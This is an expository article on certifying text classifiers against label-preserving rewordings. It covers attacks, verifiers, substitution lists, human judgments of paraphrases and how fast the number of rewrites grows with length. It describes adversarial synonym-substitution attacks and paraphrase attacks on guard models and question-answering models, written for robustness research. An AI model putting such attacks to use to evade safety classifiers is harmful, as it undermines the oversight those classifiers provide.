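# Label-preserving paraphrases and the difficulty of certifying text models against all of them

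## What it means to certify a text model

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. People can word the same message in many ways, and a good classifier should give them all the same label. Neural networks, which now do most text classification, often fail at this, and replacing a single word with a synonym can change the label. Researchers in certified robustness try to prove, for a particular text, that no rewording from a stated set changes the classifier's label.

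In some uses, failing to recognise a reworded question could have legal consequences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, discuss proposed laws that would require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks. The system would then have to recognise the question whether the user types "Are you a Robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" or something else, and no list of test questions covers every wording.

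Proofs of this kind began with image classifiers. In 2019, two groups extended them to text: Huang, Stanforth and colleagues in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, and Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Most of the vocabulary below already appears in those two papers.

### From words to label scores

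Huang and colleagues used this line from a film review in their experiments: "it's the kind of pigeonhole-resisting romp that hollywood too rarely provides." A human reader easily recognises it as praise.

A neural network computes with numbers, so its first step is an embedding, which turns each word into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). Jia and colleagues started from GloVe, a public set of vectors with 300 numbers per word, so the eleven words of the review become 3,300 numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, so the vectors for "provides" and "gives" are fairly close but not identical. Some systems instead embed a whole sentence as a single vector.

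The network then transforms these numbers through a series of layers to produce one score for each label, and the label with the highest score is the answer. If the review scores 2.0 for "positive" and 1.2 for "negative", the answer is "positive" with a margin of 0.8. Replacing a word changes its vector, which shifts both scores, and the label flips if the margin falls below zero. Huang and colleagues found that their classifier labelled the example line positive, but negative once "gives" replaced "provides".

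### The robustness claim

Write *f*(*x*) for the label that the classifier gives to a text *x*. Write *B*(*x*) for the perturbation set, the explicitly defined set of rewrites of *x* that the claim is about. The classifier is robust at *x* if

for every *x′* in *B*(*x*): *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*).

The formula does not specify which texts *B*(*x*) contains. Jia and colleagues give every word its own list of permitted alternatives and let *B*(*x*) contain every combination. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but defines *B*(*x*) as all texts within a fixed number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of the original.

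The formula requires a classifier's predictions to be stable, but not correct. A classifier that labels every review "positive" satisfies it. Many papers therefore add the correct label *y* to the condition. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), for example, requires *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) = *y*. The accuracy figures later in this section use this stricter version.

Because this claim covers every rewrite in *B*(*x*), an ordinary test cannot establish it. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) describe testing as evaluating a system in several conditions and contrast it with verification, which aims at a guarantee. Suppose *B*(*x*) holds a million rewrites and ten of them flip the label. A test of a thousand rewrites chosen at random has about a 1% chance of including any of the ten, so it will almost certainly find no failures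 even though the claim is false. Random trials do support the weaker claim that label-flipping rewrites are rare in the set, but that offers little assurance against an opponent who searches for them.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra held that testing software can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds an exception that Dijkstra also allowed, which is that if a function has finitely many possible inputs, trying all of them is a proof. Perturbation sets for text are usually finite, so the exception applies to them in principle, but they are usually far too large to test in full.

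### Attack, exhaustive check and certificate

An attack is a search for one member of *B*(*x*) that the model gets wrong. Attackers change characters, words or whole sentences, and they rarely choose the changes at random. Huang and colleagues ran HotFlip, which uses the network's gradients (which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input) to pick damaging substitutions. Jia and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm that modifies and recombines a population of 60 altered reviews over 40 rounds. A successful attack refutes the robustness claim, because the altered text is a counterexample, but failure to find one does not prove the claim.

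An exhaustive check runs the classifier on every member of *B*(*x*), so it shows whether any of them changes the prediction. Huang and colleagues were able to run one for small numbers of changes, and it found the switch from "provides" to "gives", which the HotFlip attack had missed. The gap between the attack and the exhaustive check was much wider for typos than for synonyms. With up to three typos allowed per sentence, a network trained on the attack's own examples classified 74.9% of sentences correctly under attack, but only 25.8% correctly under every permitted combination of typos. With synonyms, where the sets were much smaller, the figures were 76.8% and 74.6%. An attack can therefore be a decent guide to robustness when the set is small but a very poor one when it is large.

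A certificate is a proof that covers all of *B*(*x*) without running the classifier on each member. *SAFER* (2020), a paper on certifying models against synonym substitution, notes that without additional structural information one would have to examine every candidate sentence. To avoid this, some methods use the network's internal arithmetic, and others wrap the network in a procedure that is easier to analyse.

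### Robust accuracy from above and below

Researchers run these procedures on a collection of test texts and report the results as accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly as written. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every rewrite in the perturbation set. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier, the program that looks for certificates, proves that this holds. Since the original text belongs to its own perturbation set, the figures fall in a fixed order:

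certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 out of 100 film reviews correctly. An attack finds a rewrite that changes the classifier's label for 25 of those 90, so robust accuracy is at most 65%, and a better attack might lower that bound. A verifier then certifies 50 of the remaining 65, so robust accuracy is at least 50%. The other 15 reviews are undecided. If an exhaustive check found label-changing rewrites for four of them, robust accuracy would be 61%.

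The two bounds close in on a single quantity. For a text *x* with correct label *y*, let *m*(*x*) be the smallest margin that any rewrite produces:

*m*(*x*) = minimum over *x′* in *B*(*x*) of [score of *y* − highest score of any other label].

The classifier is robust and correct at *x* exactly when *m*(*x*), the lowest margin over *x* and its allowed rewrites, is above zero. An attack computes the margin at the rewrites it tries. The lowest value it finds is at least *m*(*x*), and if that value is negative, the classifier gets one of those rewrites wrong. A verifier computes a number that is at most *m*(*x*), so a positive result certifies the text. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, describe attack and verification as an over-estimate and an under-estimate of the same quantity.

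The two bounds are more informative when the gap between them is small. Jia and colleagues measured both on 1,000 film reviews from IMDB. One of their networks, trained specifically so that certification would succeed, reached 75.0% accuracy under attack and 74.2% certified accuracy, so its robust accuracy is known to within a point. A second network with the same architecture, whose training data included randomly reworded reviews, scored 35.2% under attack and 0.3% certified. Its robust accuracy could be almost anything between those two figures, so the 0.3% is not evidence that the network fails on nearly every review.

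The bounds also provide a check on the verifier. If an attack changes the model's prediction on a certified review, either the attack used a rewrite outside *B*(*x*) or the certificate is wrong.

### Soundness, completeness and why a robust model can fail

Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, borrow the terms "sound" and "complete" from logic. A sound verifier certifies only models that are robust at the text in question, and a complete verifier certifies all such models. Either property is easy to get alone, since a verifier that never certifies anything is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. An exhaustive check that finishes has both properties.

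Meng and colleagues observe that it is hard for a verifier to be sound, complete and fast at the same time, and that recent verifiers mostly give up completeness. They do this through over-approximation, which means computing a simpler set that contains every output the rewrites can produce and possibly others. If every output in that set has the right label, then so does every output the rewrites can produce, and the certificate is sound.

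Trouble starts with the extra outputs. Suppose the only permitted change to the review is its last verb, with three options, and a classifier produces these invented scores:

| Last verb | Positive score | Negative score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| provides | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| gives | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| offers | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Every margin is above zero, so this classifier is robust on the review. A verifier that tracks only the range of each score would find a positive score between 2.0 and 3.0 and a negative score between 1.2 and 2.4. It has to assume the worst combination, a positive score of 2.0 with a negative score of 2.4, which gives a margin of −0.4. No verb produces that combination, but the ranges alone cannot rule it out, so the verifier does not certify the classifier on this review. Ranges are unnecessary for three verbs, but they may be all that is feasible to compute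 for a long review with many replaceable words.

Verification researchers call such a refusal a false alarm. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) traces false alarms in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to this kind of approximation error. The error builds up from layer to layer, so it affects deep networks more. One remedy is to compute tighter sets, as Liu and colleagues do. Another is to train the network so that even crude sets stay small, which is how Jia and colleagues reached 74.2%. That training lowered clean accuracy to 81%, compared with 89% for a normally trained network.

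*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines a certificate as a yes-or-no function. A "yes" implies that the model's answer is stable across *B*(*x*), while a "no" leaves open whether it is. A system can act on the answers that come with a "yes" and abstain on the rest.

In deployment, the text a model receives may already have been altered, and the operator wants to know whether the original would have received the same label. The verifier must then cover every original from which the received text could have come. If the synonym lists are symmetric, so that word A is on B's list whenever B is on A's, this doesn't change which texts the verifier must cover. But if the opponent can only delete words, the verifier has to consider insertions.

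Many certificates for text also carry a small chance of error, because the verifier estimates some quantity by random sampling. The certificates in *AdaptDel*, for example, hold with probability 1 − *α*, where the user sets *α* in advance. With *α* at 0.1%, the certification procedure has at most one chance in a thousand of certifying a text that is not robust. A correct certificate still covers every member of *B*(*x*), so this error rate does not mean that one rewrite in a thousand may flip the label. Casadio and colleagues reserve the word "sound" for methods with no chance of error, while Li and colleagues count both kinds as verification and call one deterministic and the other probabilistic.

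A certificate covers only the rewrites in the chosen set *B*(*x*). A proof about synonym swaps doesn't cover reordered sentences, and a set that allows "terrible" to replace "excellent" would require the classifier to give the wrong answer. Certification therefore raises the linguistic question of which rewrites belong in *B*(*x*) and the mathematical question of how to prove a claim about all of them when there are too many to try.

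## Which rewrites preserve the label

Researchers usually justify a perturbation set by arguing that its members mean the same as the original text. A certificate requires that they have the same correct label, which is a slightly different condition. Rewrites that keep the meaning usually keep the label, but some change it, and some rewrites that change the meaning leave the label the same.

### Same meaning, similar meaning, same label

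On a strict definition, two sentences are paraphrases only if they mean exactly the same thing. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, point out that linguists accept much looser pairs, which they call quasi-paraphrases: rewordings that convey approximately the same meaning. In their example of a school saying its buses "seat 40 students each", replacing "seat" with "accommodate" changes almost nothing. Replacing it with "cram in" adds a complaint about crowding, but Bhagat and Hovy still accept the result as a quasi-paraphrase. They even accept "Google bought YouTube" as a rewording of "Google is in talks to buy YouTube".

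In *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024) found no universally accepted definition of a paraphrase in the literature. They identified 25 rewriting tasks that count as paraphrasing and divided them into those that require equivalent meaning and those that require only similar meaning.

Whether a rewrite preserves the label depends on the task as well as the wording. Suppose a classifier sorts statements about a school into neutral and critical. In a statement about school transport, changing "seat" to "cram in" keeps the rough meaning but moves the statement from neutral to critical. A classifier that sorts the same statements by topic should give both versions the same label.

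A rewrite can change a text's meaning without changing its label. In an example from Jia and colleagues, an attacker replaces "best" with "better" in a favourable film review, which weakens the praise but leaves the review favourable. Even a rewrite that keeps the exact meaning may change the label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that tells Modern English from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" can preserve a passage's meaning but change its correct label.

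Write *Y*(*x*) for the correct label of a text *x*. The texts that share its label form the set

*L*(*x*) = { *x′* : *Y*(*x′*) = *Y*(*x*) }.

The set *L*(*x*) is far too large to certify. If *x* is a favourable film review, *L*(*x*) contains every other favourable review of any film, so certifying them all would mean proving that the classifier never misses a favourable review. Researchers therefore use closeness in meaning or wording to pick out a manageable part of *L*(*x*), and assume that the perturbation set *B*(*x*) lies entirely inside *L*(*x*).

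Some kinds of rewording are much safer than others. Bhagat and Hovy listed 25 operations that produce quasi-paraphrases, applied each to ten sentences and asked two annotators whether the results were acceptable. Synonym substitution succeeded 95% of the time, and replacing a word with its antonym and adding a negation succeeded 65% of the time. Replacing a person with the device they operate ("the pilot took off" to "the plane took off") succeeded only 30% of the time. The samples were small, and for the synonym substitutions someone had checked by hand that each sentence used the word in the intended sense. Programs that build substitution lists often skip that check.

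### How researchers build the lists

Most substitution lists start from word vectors. These reflect the contexts in which words appear, so "good" can end up near "bad". Counter-fitting adjusts the vectors to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Following an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, Jia and colleagues took each word's eight nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted space and discarded any beyond a fixed distance.

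They then applied a language model, a program that estimates how probable a text is. They kept a substitution only if it did not lower the text's log-probability by more than a set amount. This filter removes words that do not fit the sentence, but it does not check whether the meaning has changed, and "the film was bad" may be just as probable as "the film was good".

Jia and colleagues also changed when the filter runs. The earlier attack recomputed neighbours and scores after every swap, so one swap could change which others were allowed, and the attacker could replace the same word repeatedly. That made the perturbation set hard to define and let the meaning drift. Jia and colleagues instead computed every list from the original sentence and allowed one replacement per position. This set is easy to define, but the filter no longer checks whether several approved swaps make sense together.

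Other attacks draw candidate replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, or from BERT, a language model that predicts a hidden word from the words around it. BERT's predictions fit the context but need not be synonyms of the original word.

The Paraphrase Database also covers whole phrases. Ganitkevitch, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2013), in *PPDB*, built it from translated texts, on the assumption that two English phrases with the same foreign translation mean the same thing. For instance, the German word "festgenommen" links "thrown into jail" with "imprisoned". The probability of rewording phrase *e*₁ as *e*₂ adds up the routes through every shared translation *f*:

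*p*(*e*₂ | *e*₁) ≈ Σ over *f* of *p*(*e*₂ | *f*) · *p*(*f* | *e*₁).

The English part of the Paraphrase Database (PPDB) has over 220 million pairs, of which about 52 million match an expression with itself. It includes phrases and grammatical patterns, such as the change from "the X of the Y" to "the Y's X", which a list of single-word swaps cannot express. It also contains errors, some of them from wrongly aligned translations. When Ganitkevitch and colleagues rated 1,900 sampled pairs themselves, the ratings rose with the database's scores. Discarding low-scoring pairs therefore leaves a smaller collection with a smaller share of errors, though no cutoff guarantees that every remaining pair is a valid paraphrase.

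### Paraphrases written and judged by language models

Large language models can change a sentence's structure as well as its words. Researchers now often use one model to write the paraphrases and another, or sometimes the same one, to judge whether they keep the meaning.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used this method to test guard models, which are classifiers that decide whether a chatbot's reply is safe. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both wrote the paraphrases and judged them. They tested the judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, counting a rating of 4 or more as equivalent. Of the pairs the judge accepted, 64% were equivalent, and these made up 57% of all the equivalent pairs. Accepting only answers to which the judge assigned at least 98% probability raised the first figure to 92% but cut the second to 6.5%.

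Only about a quarter of those test pairs were equivalent. A model asked to paraphrase probably produces a higher share of good pairs, so in actual use the judge's acceptances may be correct more than 64% of the time. Still, some of the published examples are doubtful. One paraphrase changes "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" to "They should go back to their own country," which lowered the guard model's safety score from 0.50 to 0.02. The second sentence is a familiar taunt against immigrants, so a human moderator might also label the two differently.

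In factual question answering, the correct answer takes the place of the label. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to paraphrase questions so that the correct answer stays the same but other models get it wrong. A paraphrase earned no reward if a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judged that it had changed the question. The judge's instructions ruled out added conditions and any change to entities, times, places, numbers or relationships.

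On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions, the judge, DeepSeek-V3, accepted 87.46% of the trained model's paraphrases. Two other language models accepted 83.72% and 85.82%. Yu and colleagues also had at least three graduate students annotate each of 500 pairs drawn from 100 questions, and by majority vote the students accepted 83%. These rates are close, but the people and models may have accepted different pairs. DeepSeek-V3 also supplied the training signal, so the trained model may have learned to write paraphrases that this particular judge accepts.

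Yu and colleagues also found that models differ in how they balance preserving meaning against variety. Qwen3-8B preserved the meaning in 98.71% of cases but scored only 0.48 for diversity because it often produced near-copies, so a high preservation rate can mean that the paraphrases barely differ from the original. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.90 for diversity but preserved the meaning in only 64.68% of cases. DeepSeek-V3 did well on both, with 96.41% and 0.88.

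Whichever model writes them, the paraphrases are only a sample, and a certificate needs a complete set.

### Similarity does not chain

A chain of near-synonyms, unlike a chain of exact synonyms, can lead to a word with a different meaning because small differences add up. "Good" is close to "decent", "decent" to "passable", "passable" to "mediocre" and "mediocre" to "poor", but "good" is not close to "poor".

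Jia and colleagues considered giving all similar words the same vector, which would make a model immune to swaps between them. If "good" shares a vector with "decent" and "decent" shares one with "passable", all three words share it, so each group has to include neighbours of neighbours. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A model that treated these words alike could hardly recognise a favourable review. Of the remaining 30,878 words, 79% had no neighbours.

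Counter-fitting pushed direct antonyms apart but left them connected by chains of intermediate words, so repeated substitutions could still drift from a word to its antonym. A substitution set avoids most of this drift because each word moves only one step from the original.

Chains of permitted one-word swaps limit how many texts anyone can certify. Suppose such a chain leads from "a good film" to "a terrible film". A certificate for any text in the chain proves that the next text gets the same label. If every text had a certificate, the whole chain would get one label, which would be wrong at one end. A classifier that labels both ends correctly must therefore lack a certificate for at least one text in the chain, however good the verifier is. This is reasonable, because at least one of the swaps should change the label.

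### How readers judge the substitutions

Morris and colleagues asked people whether two well-known synonym attacks preserve meaning. One was TextFooler, and the other was the genetic attack whose word lists Jia and colleagues adapted. Both use counter-fitted vectors but search for damaging swaps in different ways. For each combination of attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues took 100 altered texts that had fooled a classifier and collected ten ratings of each. Raters saw the original beside the altered version and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the proposed minimum of 4. Morris and colleagues also warn that asking how "similar" two texts are inflates scores, because people rate texts with many shared words as similar even when the meaning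 differs.

They then tightened TextFooler's similarity limits until raters on average agreed that the rewrites preserved the meaning, and added a grammar checker. On three review datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. Many of the original successes probably relied on poor substitutions, but the drop overstates how many, because stricter limits also exclude some legitimate rewrites.

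A rewrite that scores poorly for meaning may still keep its label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 participants to label film and service reviews as positive or negative. Some of the reviews had been altered by one of nine word-substitution attacks. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered texts, without seeing the original of any altered text. Participants gave the dataset's label to 88.78% of the unaltered texts and 71.86% of the altered ones.

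The results varied widely between attacks. For six of them, the table lists the source of the substitute words and the share of altered texts that participants gave the original label.

| Attack | Source of substitute words | Original label given |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | masked language model | 55.4% |
| CLARE | masked language model | 55.4% |
| BERT-Attack | masked language model | 71.1% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% |
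| Genetic attack, faster version | counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% |

With two labels, guessing would score about 50%, so readers could tell very little about the original sentiment from texts produced by BAE and CLARE. Results for the two attacks that used counter-fitted vectors did not differ significantly from those for unaltered text. Morris and colleagues found that these same two kinds of attack preserved meaning poorly. Together, the studies suggest that such substitutions often damage a review's meaning without changing whether it is favourable.

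Both studies looked only at altered texts that had fooled a classifier. An average member of a substitution set may well be more likely to preserve the label than these texts, since an attacker searches for unusual combinations. But a certificate has to cover the unusual combinations too, so the attacked texts are relevant to it.

Bad substitutions arise partly because attacks choose synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 word swaps that PWWS made in news articles. Only 20.2% used a synonym for the sense the word had in its sentence, while 75.4% used a synonym for another sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits but "urge" does not, although WordNet lists both as synonyms of "recommend".

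Chiang and Lee also found that the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of each attacked word included, on average, about one WordNet synonym, usually for the wrong sense of the word. The lists are better for certification than this suggests, because Jia and colleagues used eight neighbours instead of 30, and a word that WordNet does not list as a synonym can still leave a review's label unchanged.

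Automatic filters miss many of these errors. Some attacks compare sentence vectors before and after a word swap and reject the swap if the similarity falls too far. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with antonyms lowered this similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even replacing them with random common words usually left the similarity above 0.80, while attacks often set the minimum at around 0.85 or lower.

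### Hard cases

Whether a word swap preserves the label can depend on the task. If a list allows "aloud" to replace "loudly", a film review might become "the final act fails aloud", which is odd English but still a criticism, so the label stays the same. In a software review, "fails loudly" can be praise, because programmers prefer a program that reports its errors to one that hides them. "Fails aloud" loses the idiom, so a reader may take it as a complaint.

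"Polite" can replace "thoughtful" when describing a guest who sends a thank-you note, but not when describing a documentary. A "thoughtful documentary" has interesting ideas, and calling it "polite" makes it sound timid. Chiang and Lee measured this wrong-sense problem, which a language-model filter may not catch because both phrases are fluent.

Negation makes small differences in meaning matter more. "Bad" and "awful" are close in meaning, but "not bad" is mild praise and "not awful" is barely praise. Words that work like negations, such as "hardly", cause similar problems. In one attack listed by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". The classifier's label changed from negative to positive, so the attack counted as a success. But "hardly memorable" means the film is easy to forget, while "just memorable"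 suggests it is not, so there was some reason for the label to change.

Negation also allows valid rewrites that word lists miss. In an example from Bhagat and Hovy, "Pat ate" can become "Pat did not starve". This works only if the writer both changes the verb and adds "not", so a set built by replacing one word with another cannot include it.

Irony depends on tone and on what the reader expects. "Oh great, another sequel" is usually a complaint, while "Oh good, another sequel" can more easily be sincere, even though "good" is the milder word. Readers may disagree about the label of the original as well as the rewrite. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people disagreed with the dataset's label on about one unaltered review in nine, so for some texts there may be no clear fact about which rewrites preserve the label.

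### When a rewrite in the set deserves another label

Suppose *B*(*x*) contains a text *x*\* whose correct label differs from that of *x*. A certificate at *x* proves that the classifier gives both texts the same label, so the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them. A perfect classifier would label them differently, so no sound verifier could certify it at *x*.

Rewrites that change the label limit the certified accuracy that a perfect classifier can reach. Suppose 20 of 100 test reviews have at least one such rewrite in their perturbation sets. A perfect classifier could then reach a certified accuracy of at most 80%. A classifier that reached 90% would have certificates for at least ten of those 20 reviews, and it would mislabel at least one rewrite of each by ignoring a change that affects the label.

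A few bad entries are enough to cause this. A review with 50 replaceable words and four alternatives for each has 200 possible single-word swaps. If each swap independently had a 1% chance of changing the correct label, 87% of such reviews would have at least one swap that changed it. Lists that are 99% accurate may be good enough for generating training examples, but a certificate covers every entry.

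The standard reply is that a certificate applies only to its stated set. Jia and colleagues describe their goal as correct predictions on all inputs within "some known perturbation neighborhood", and call this necessary but not sufficient for understanding language. The reply is logically correct, because a bad entry in a substitution list does not invalidate the proof. Stating the set also lets critics inspect the lists and object to particular words.

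Someone who deploys a classifier wants to know that it will handle real rewordings correctly. To show this, a certificate must cover a set that contains only label-preserving rewrites and includes the ones people actually use. No verifier can establish either property from the network's arithmetic, and human readers can check only a sample of the rewrites.

A proof about a set of rewrites also covers every smaller set inside it, so the certificate still holds after someone removes a bad word from a list, although the classifier will still mislabel the rewrites this excludes. Adding a missing word requires a new proof. When certification fails, the user has to find out whether the classifier is fragile, the verifier's bounds are too loose, or the set contains a rewrite that should have changed the label.

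## How many rewrites a sentence has

A few alternatives for each word can produce a large perturbation set, because each choice can combine with all the others. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, use the example "I like to eat lunch in this cafe". They list three alternatives each for "like" and "cafe", two each for "eat", "lunch", "in" and "this", and none for "I" or "to". One possible rewrite is "I love to have brunch in this eatery". Counting the original words as options, the sentence has 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 1,296 versions.

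### Counting word substitutions

Suppose a text has *n* places where a word can change, and let *s*ᵢ be the number of options at place *i*, including the original word. If the choices are independent, the number of versions is

*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ.

Many robustness claims also limit how many words may change at once. Suppose every place has *v* alternatives to the original word. There are C(*n*, *i*) ways to choose which *i* places to change, and then *v*ⁱ ways to fill them. With at most *r* changes, the total is

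Σ over *i* from 0 to *r* of C(*n*, *i*) · *v*ⁱ.

For 24 words with three alternatives each, there is one version with no changes, 72 with one change and 276 × 9 = 2,484 with two. A limit of two changes therefore allows 2,557 versions. With no limit, there are 4²⁴ versions, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, because each word can be kept or replaced by any of its three alternatives. The table gives the totals for other limits and for a text twice as long.

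| Most words that may change | 24-word text | 48-word text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 145 |
| 2 | 2,557 | 10,297 |
| 4 | 917,911 | 16,238,269 |
| A quarter of the words | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 4.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| No limit | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 7.9 × 10²⁸ |

If the maximum number of changes *r* stays fixed, the number of possible rewrites grows roughly like *n* to the power *r*, where *n* is the sentence length. With exactly two changes, for example, doubling the length multiplies the number of rewrites by about four. With no limit on changes, the number grows exponentially, so doubling the length squares it. Growth is also exponential if the limit rises in proportion to the length.

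### Why the growth is exponential

The number of real paraphrases grows exponentially with a text's length if the number of places where the wording can change grows in proportion to length and choices at different places combine almost freely. For example, if half the words in an *n*-word text have one acceptable alternative each and all the choices combine, the text has at least 2^(*n*/2) versions, which is about a thousand for 20 words and 10¹⁵ for 100.

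Longer texts have more places for change, since every added sentence brings its own nouns, verbs and connectives. The assumption that these changes combine freely is more doubtful, because choices interact. *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations* (Bojar, Macháček and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from Czech, a language with many word endings. In English, "The city council approved a new regulation" has 18 versions if a writer can choose from two subjects, three verbs and three objects. In Czech, the verb's ending must match the subject's gender, and the verb determines the object's grammatical case. The same choices therefore involve two subjects, six verb forms and nine object forms, and treating them as independent would give 108 combinations instead of 18.

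Only 18 of the 108 strings are grammatical, because the words' endings have to agree. These 18 still include every combination of subject, verb and object.

Some interactions do remove word choices. Suppose every word has one alternative, but two neighbouring words may not both change. Let *F*(*n*) be the number of versions of an *n*-word text. If the last word stays the same, the rest of the text has *F*(*n* − 1) versions. If the last word changes, the one before it must stay the same, which leaves *F*(*n* − 2) versions of the remaining words. So

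*F*(*n*) = *F*(*n* − 1) + *F*(*n* − 2), with *F*(1) = 2 and *F*(2) = 3.

These are Fibonacci numbers. A 20-word text has 17,711 versions under this rule, compared with 1,048,576 without it. The rule removes 98% of the versions, but the count still grows exponentially, because each extra word multiplies it by about 1.62 instead of 2.

The same is true whenever a word choice can affect only words up to *d* places away. A writer can then vary every (*d* + 1)th word and leave the others alone. The varied words are too far apart to interact, so the text has at least about 2^(*n*/(*d* + 1)) versions. If *d* is 4, a 100-word text has at least about a million versions.

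Only a restriction on the text as a whole can stop the number of rewrites from growing exponentially with length. If the writer could choose only between formal and informal wording and had to keep to one throughout, even a very long text would have only two versions. A fixed limit on the total shift in meaning would also prevent exponential growth. If each changed word shifts the meaning slightly, only a fixed number of words can change, however long the text is, and the number of rewrites grows as a power of the length.

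Some choices in real texts must stay consistent throughout, such as British or American spelling, but these are a small share of all the choices. Researchers may impose a fixed budget of word changes when they define a perturbation set, but this is not a rule of language, because someone rewording a long review can change more words than someone rewording a short one.

### Storing many sentences in a word network

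A word network, also called a lattice, can compactly represent 10¹⁴ sentences, which are too many to write out. It consists of points joined by arrows, with a word on each arrow, and every route from the start to the end spells out a sentence. *LatticeGen* (2023), a paper on hiding generated text among decoys, uses a simple form with *N* words at each of *T* steps. This form represents *N*ᵀ sequences but stores only *T* × *N* words. With four options at each of 24 places, 96 stored words represent all 2.8 × 10¹⁴ versions.

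A program can also count the sentences without listing them. It assigns 1 to the starting point, then moves forward, giving each later point the sum of the numbers at the start of every arrow leading into it. The number at the end point is the total number of sentences.

Text generation systems have long used word networks. *Two-level, Many-Paths Generation* describes using them when a system does not know whether a noun should be singular or plural, or definite or indefinite. In *Syntax-based Alignment of Multiple Translations*, Pang, Knight and Marcu (2003) built each network from 11 English translations of the same Chinese sentence. They worked out the grammatical structure of each translation and merged the parts that matched. If one translation began "12 persons" and another "twelve people", the network allowed either form of the number with either noun. The 11 translations of one sentence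 about a battle produced 49 different sentences.

Merging can also join parts that do not belong together. An older method that ignored grammatical structure produced a network containing the words "at least 12 people lost their people died in the fighting". To measure such errors, Pang and colleagues took words that no original translation used twice and calculated how often they appeared twice in a sentence from the network. The average was 3.0% for the older method and 0.35% for theirs.

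Xu, Jonnalagadda and Durrett (2021), in *Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices*, applied merging to neural text generators by combining partial sentences that had similar lengths and ended in the same few words. Beam search, a standard way of generating text, instead keeps a fixed number of promising partial sentences and discards the rest. It can therefore reach only a constant number of a sentence's potentially billions of paraphrases, as Hu, Singh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Large-scale, Diverse, Paraphrastic Bitexts via Sampling and Clustering*.

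For news summaries, beam search gave 20 versions on average, while the most aggressive form of merging gave 95,744. The true average was probably higher, because Xu and colleagues capped the count at 10,000 routes to any one point. Grammar errors rose from 0.3% to 1.4% of tokens (words or parts of words), and one network included summaries beginning "GPs, nurses and nurses should". Some versions also differed in their facts, such as the year a company was founded. The routes through a network therefore can't all be counted as valid paraphrases unless someone has checked how its parts combine.

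### Hundreds of billions of translations

Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, had people build such networks by hand. They wanted to score machine translations by their distance from the nearest correct translation, which requires a nearly complete set of correct translations. They chose 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words, and asked annotators to write as many English versions of each as they could.

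The annotators used a web tool that builds sentences from "cards", each holding interchangeable wordings of one phrase. Dreyer and Marcu illustrate it with the Spanish for "the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi". One card holds five titles, including "prime minister", "premier" and "head of government". Another holds "Silvio Berlusconi" and "Berlusconi". A third card places the title in two patterns, "the Italian …" and "the … of Italy", and a fourth combines the result with the name in three arrangements. These four cards produce 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 60 versions of the phrase.

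Some annotators were native speakers of Arabic or Chinese who translated the original sentence. Others were native English speakers who reworded a good human translation, in some cases with three further translations for inspiration. At least three annotators worked on each sentence under each arrangement, and they typically took two to two and a half hours per sentence. The table shows the median number of versions per sentence.

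| Networks included | From Arabic | From Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1.5 × 10⁶ | 5.2 × 10⁶ |
| Two annotators | 4.7 × 10⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁸ |
| All annotators, whole sentences pooled | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| All annotators, phrases mixed | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 8.5 × 10¹¹ |

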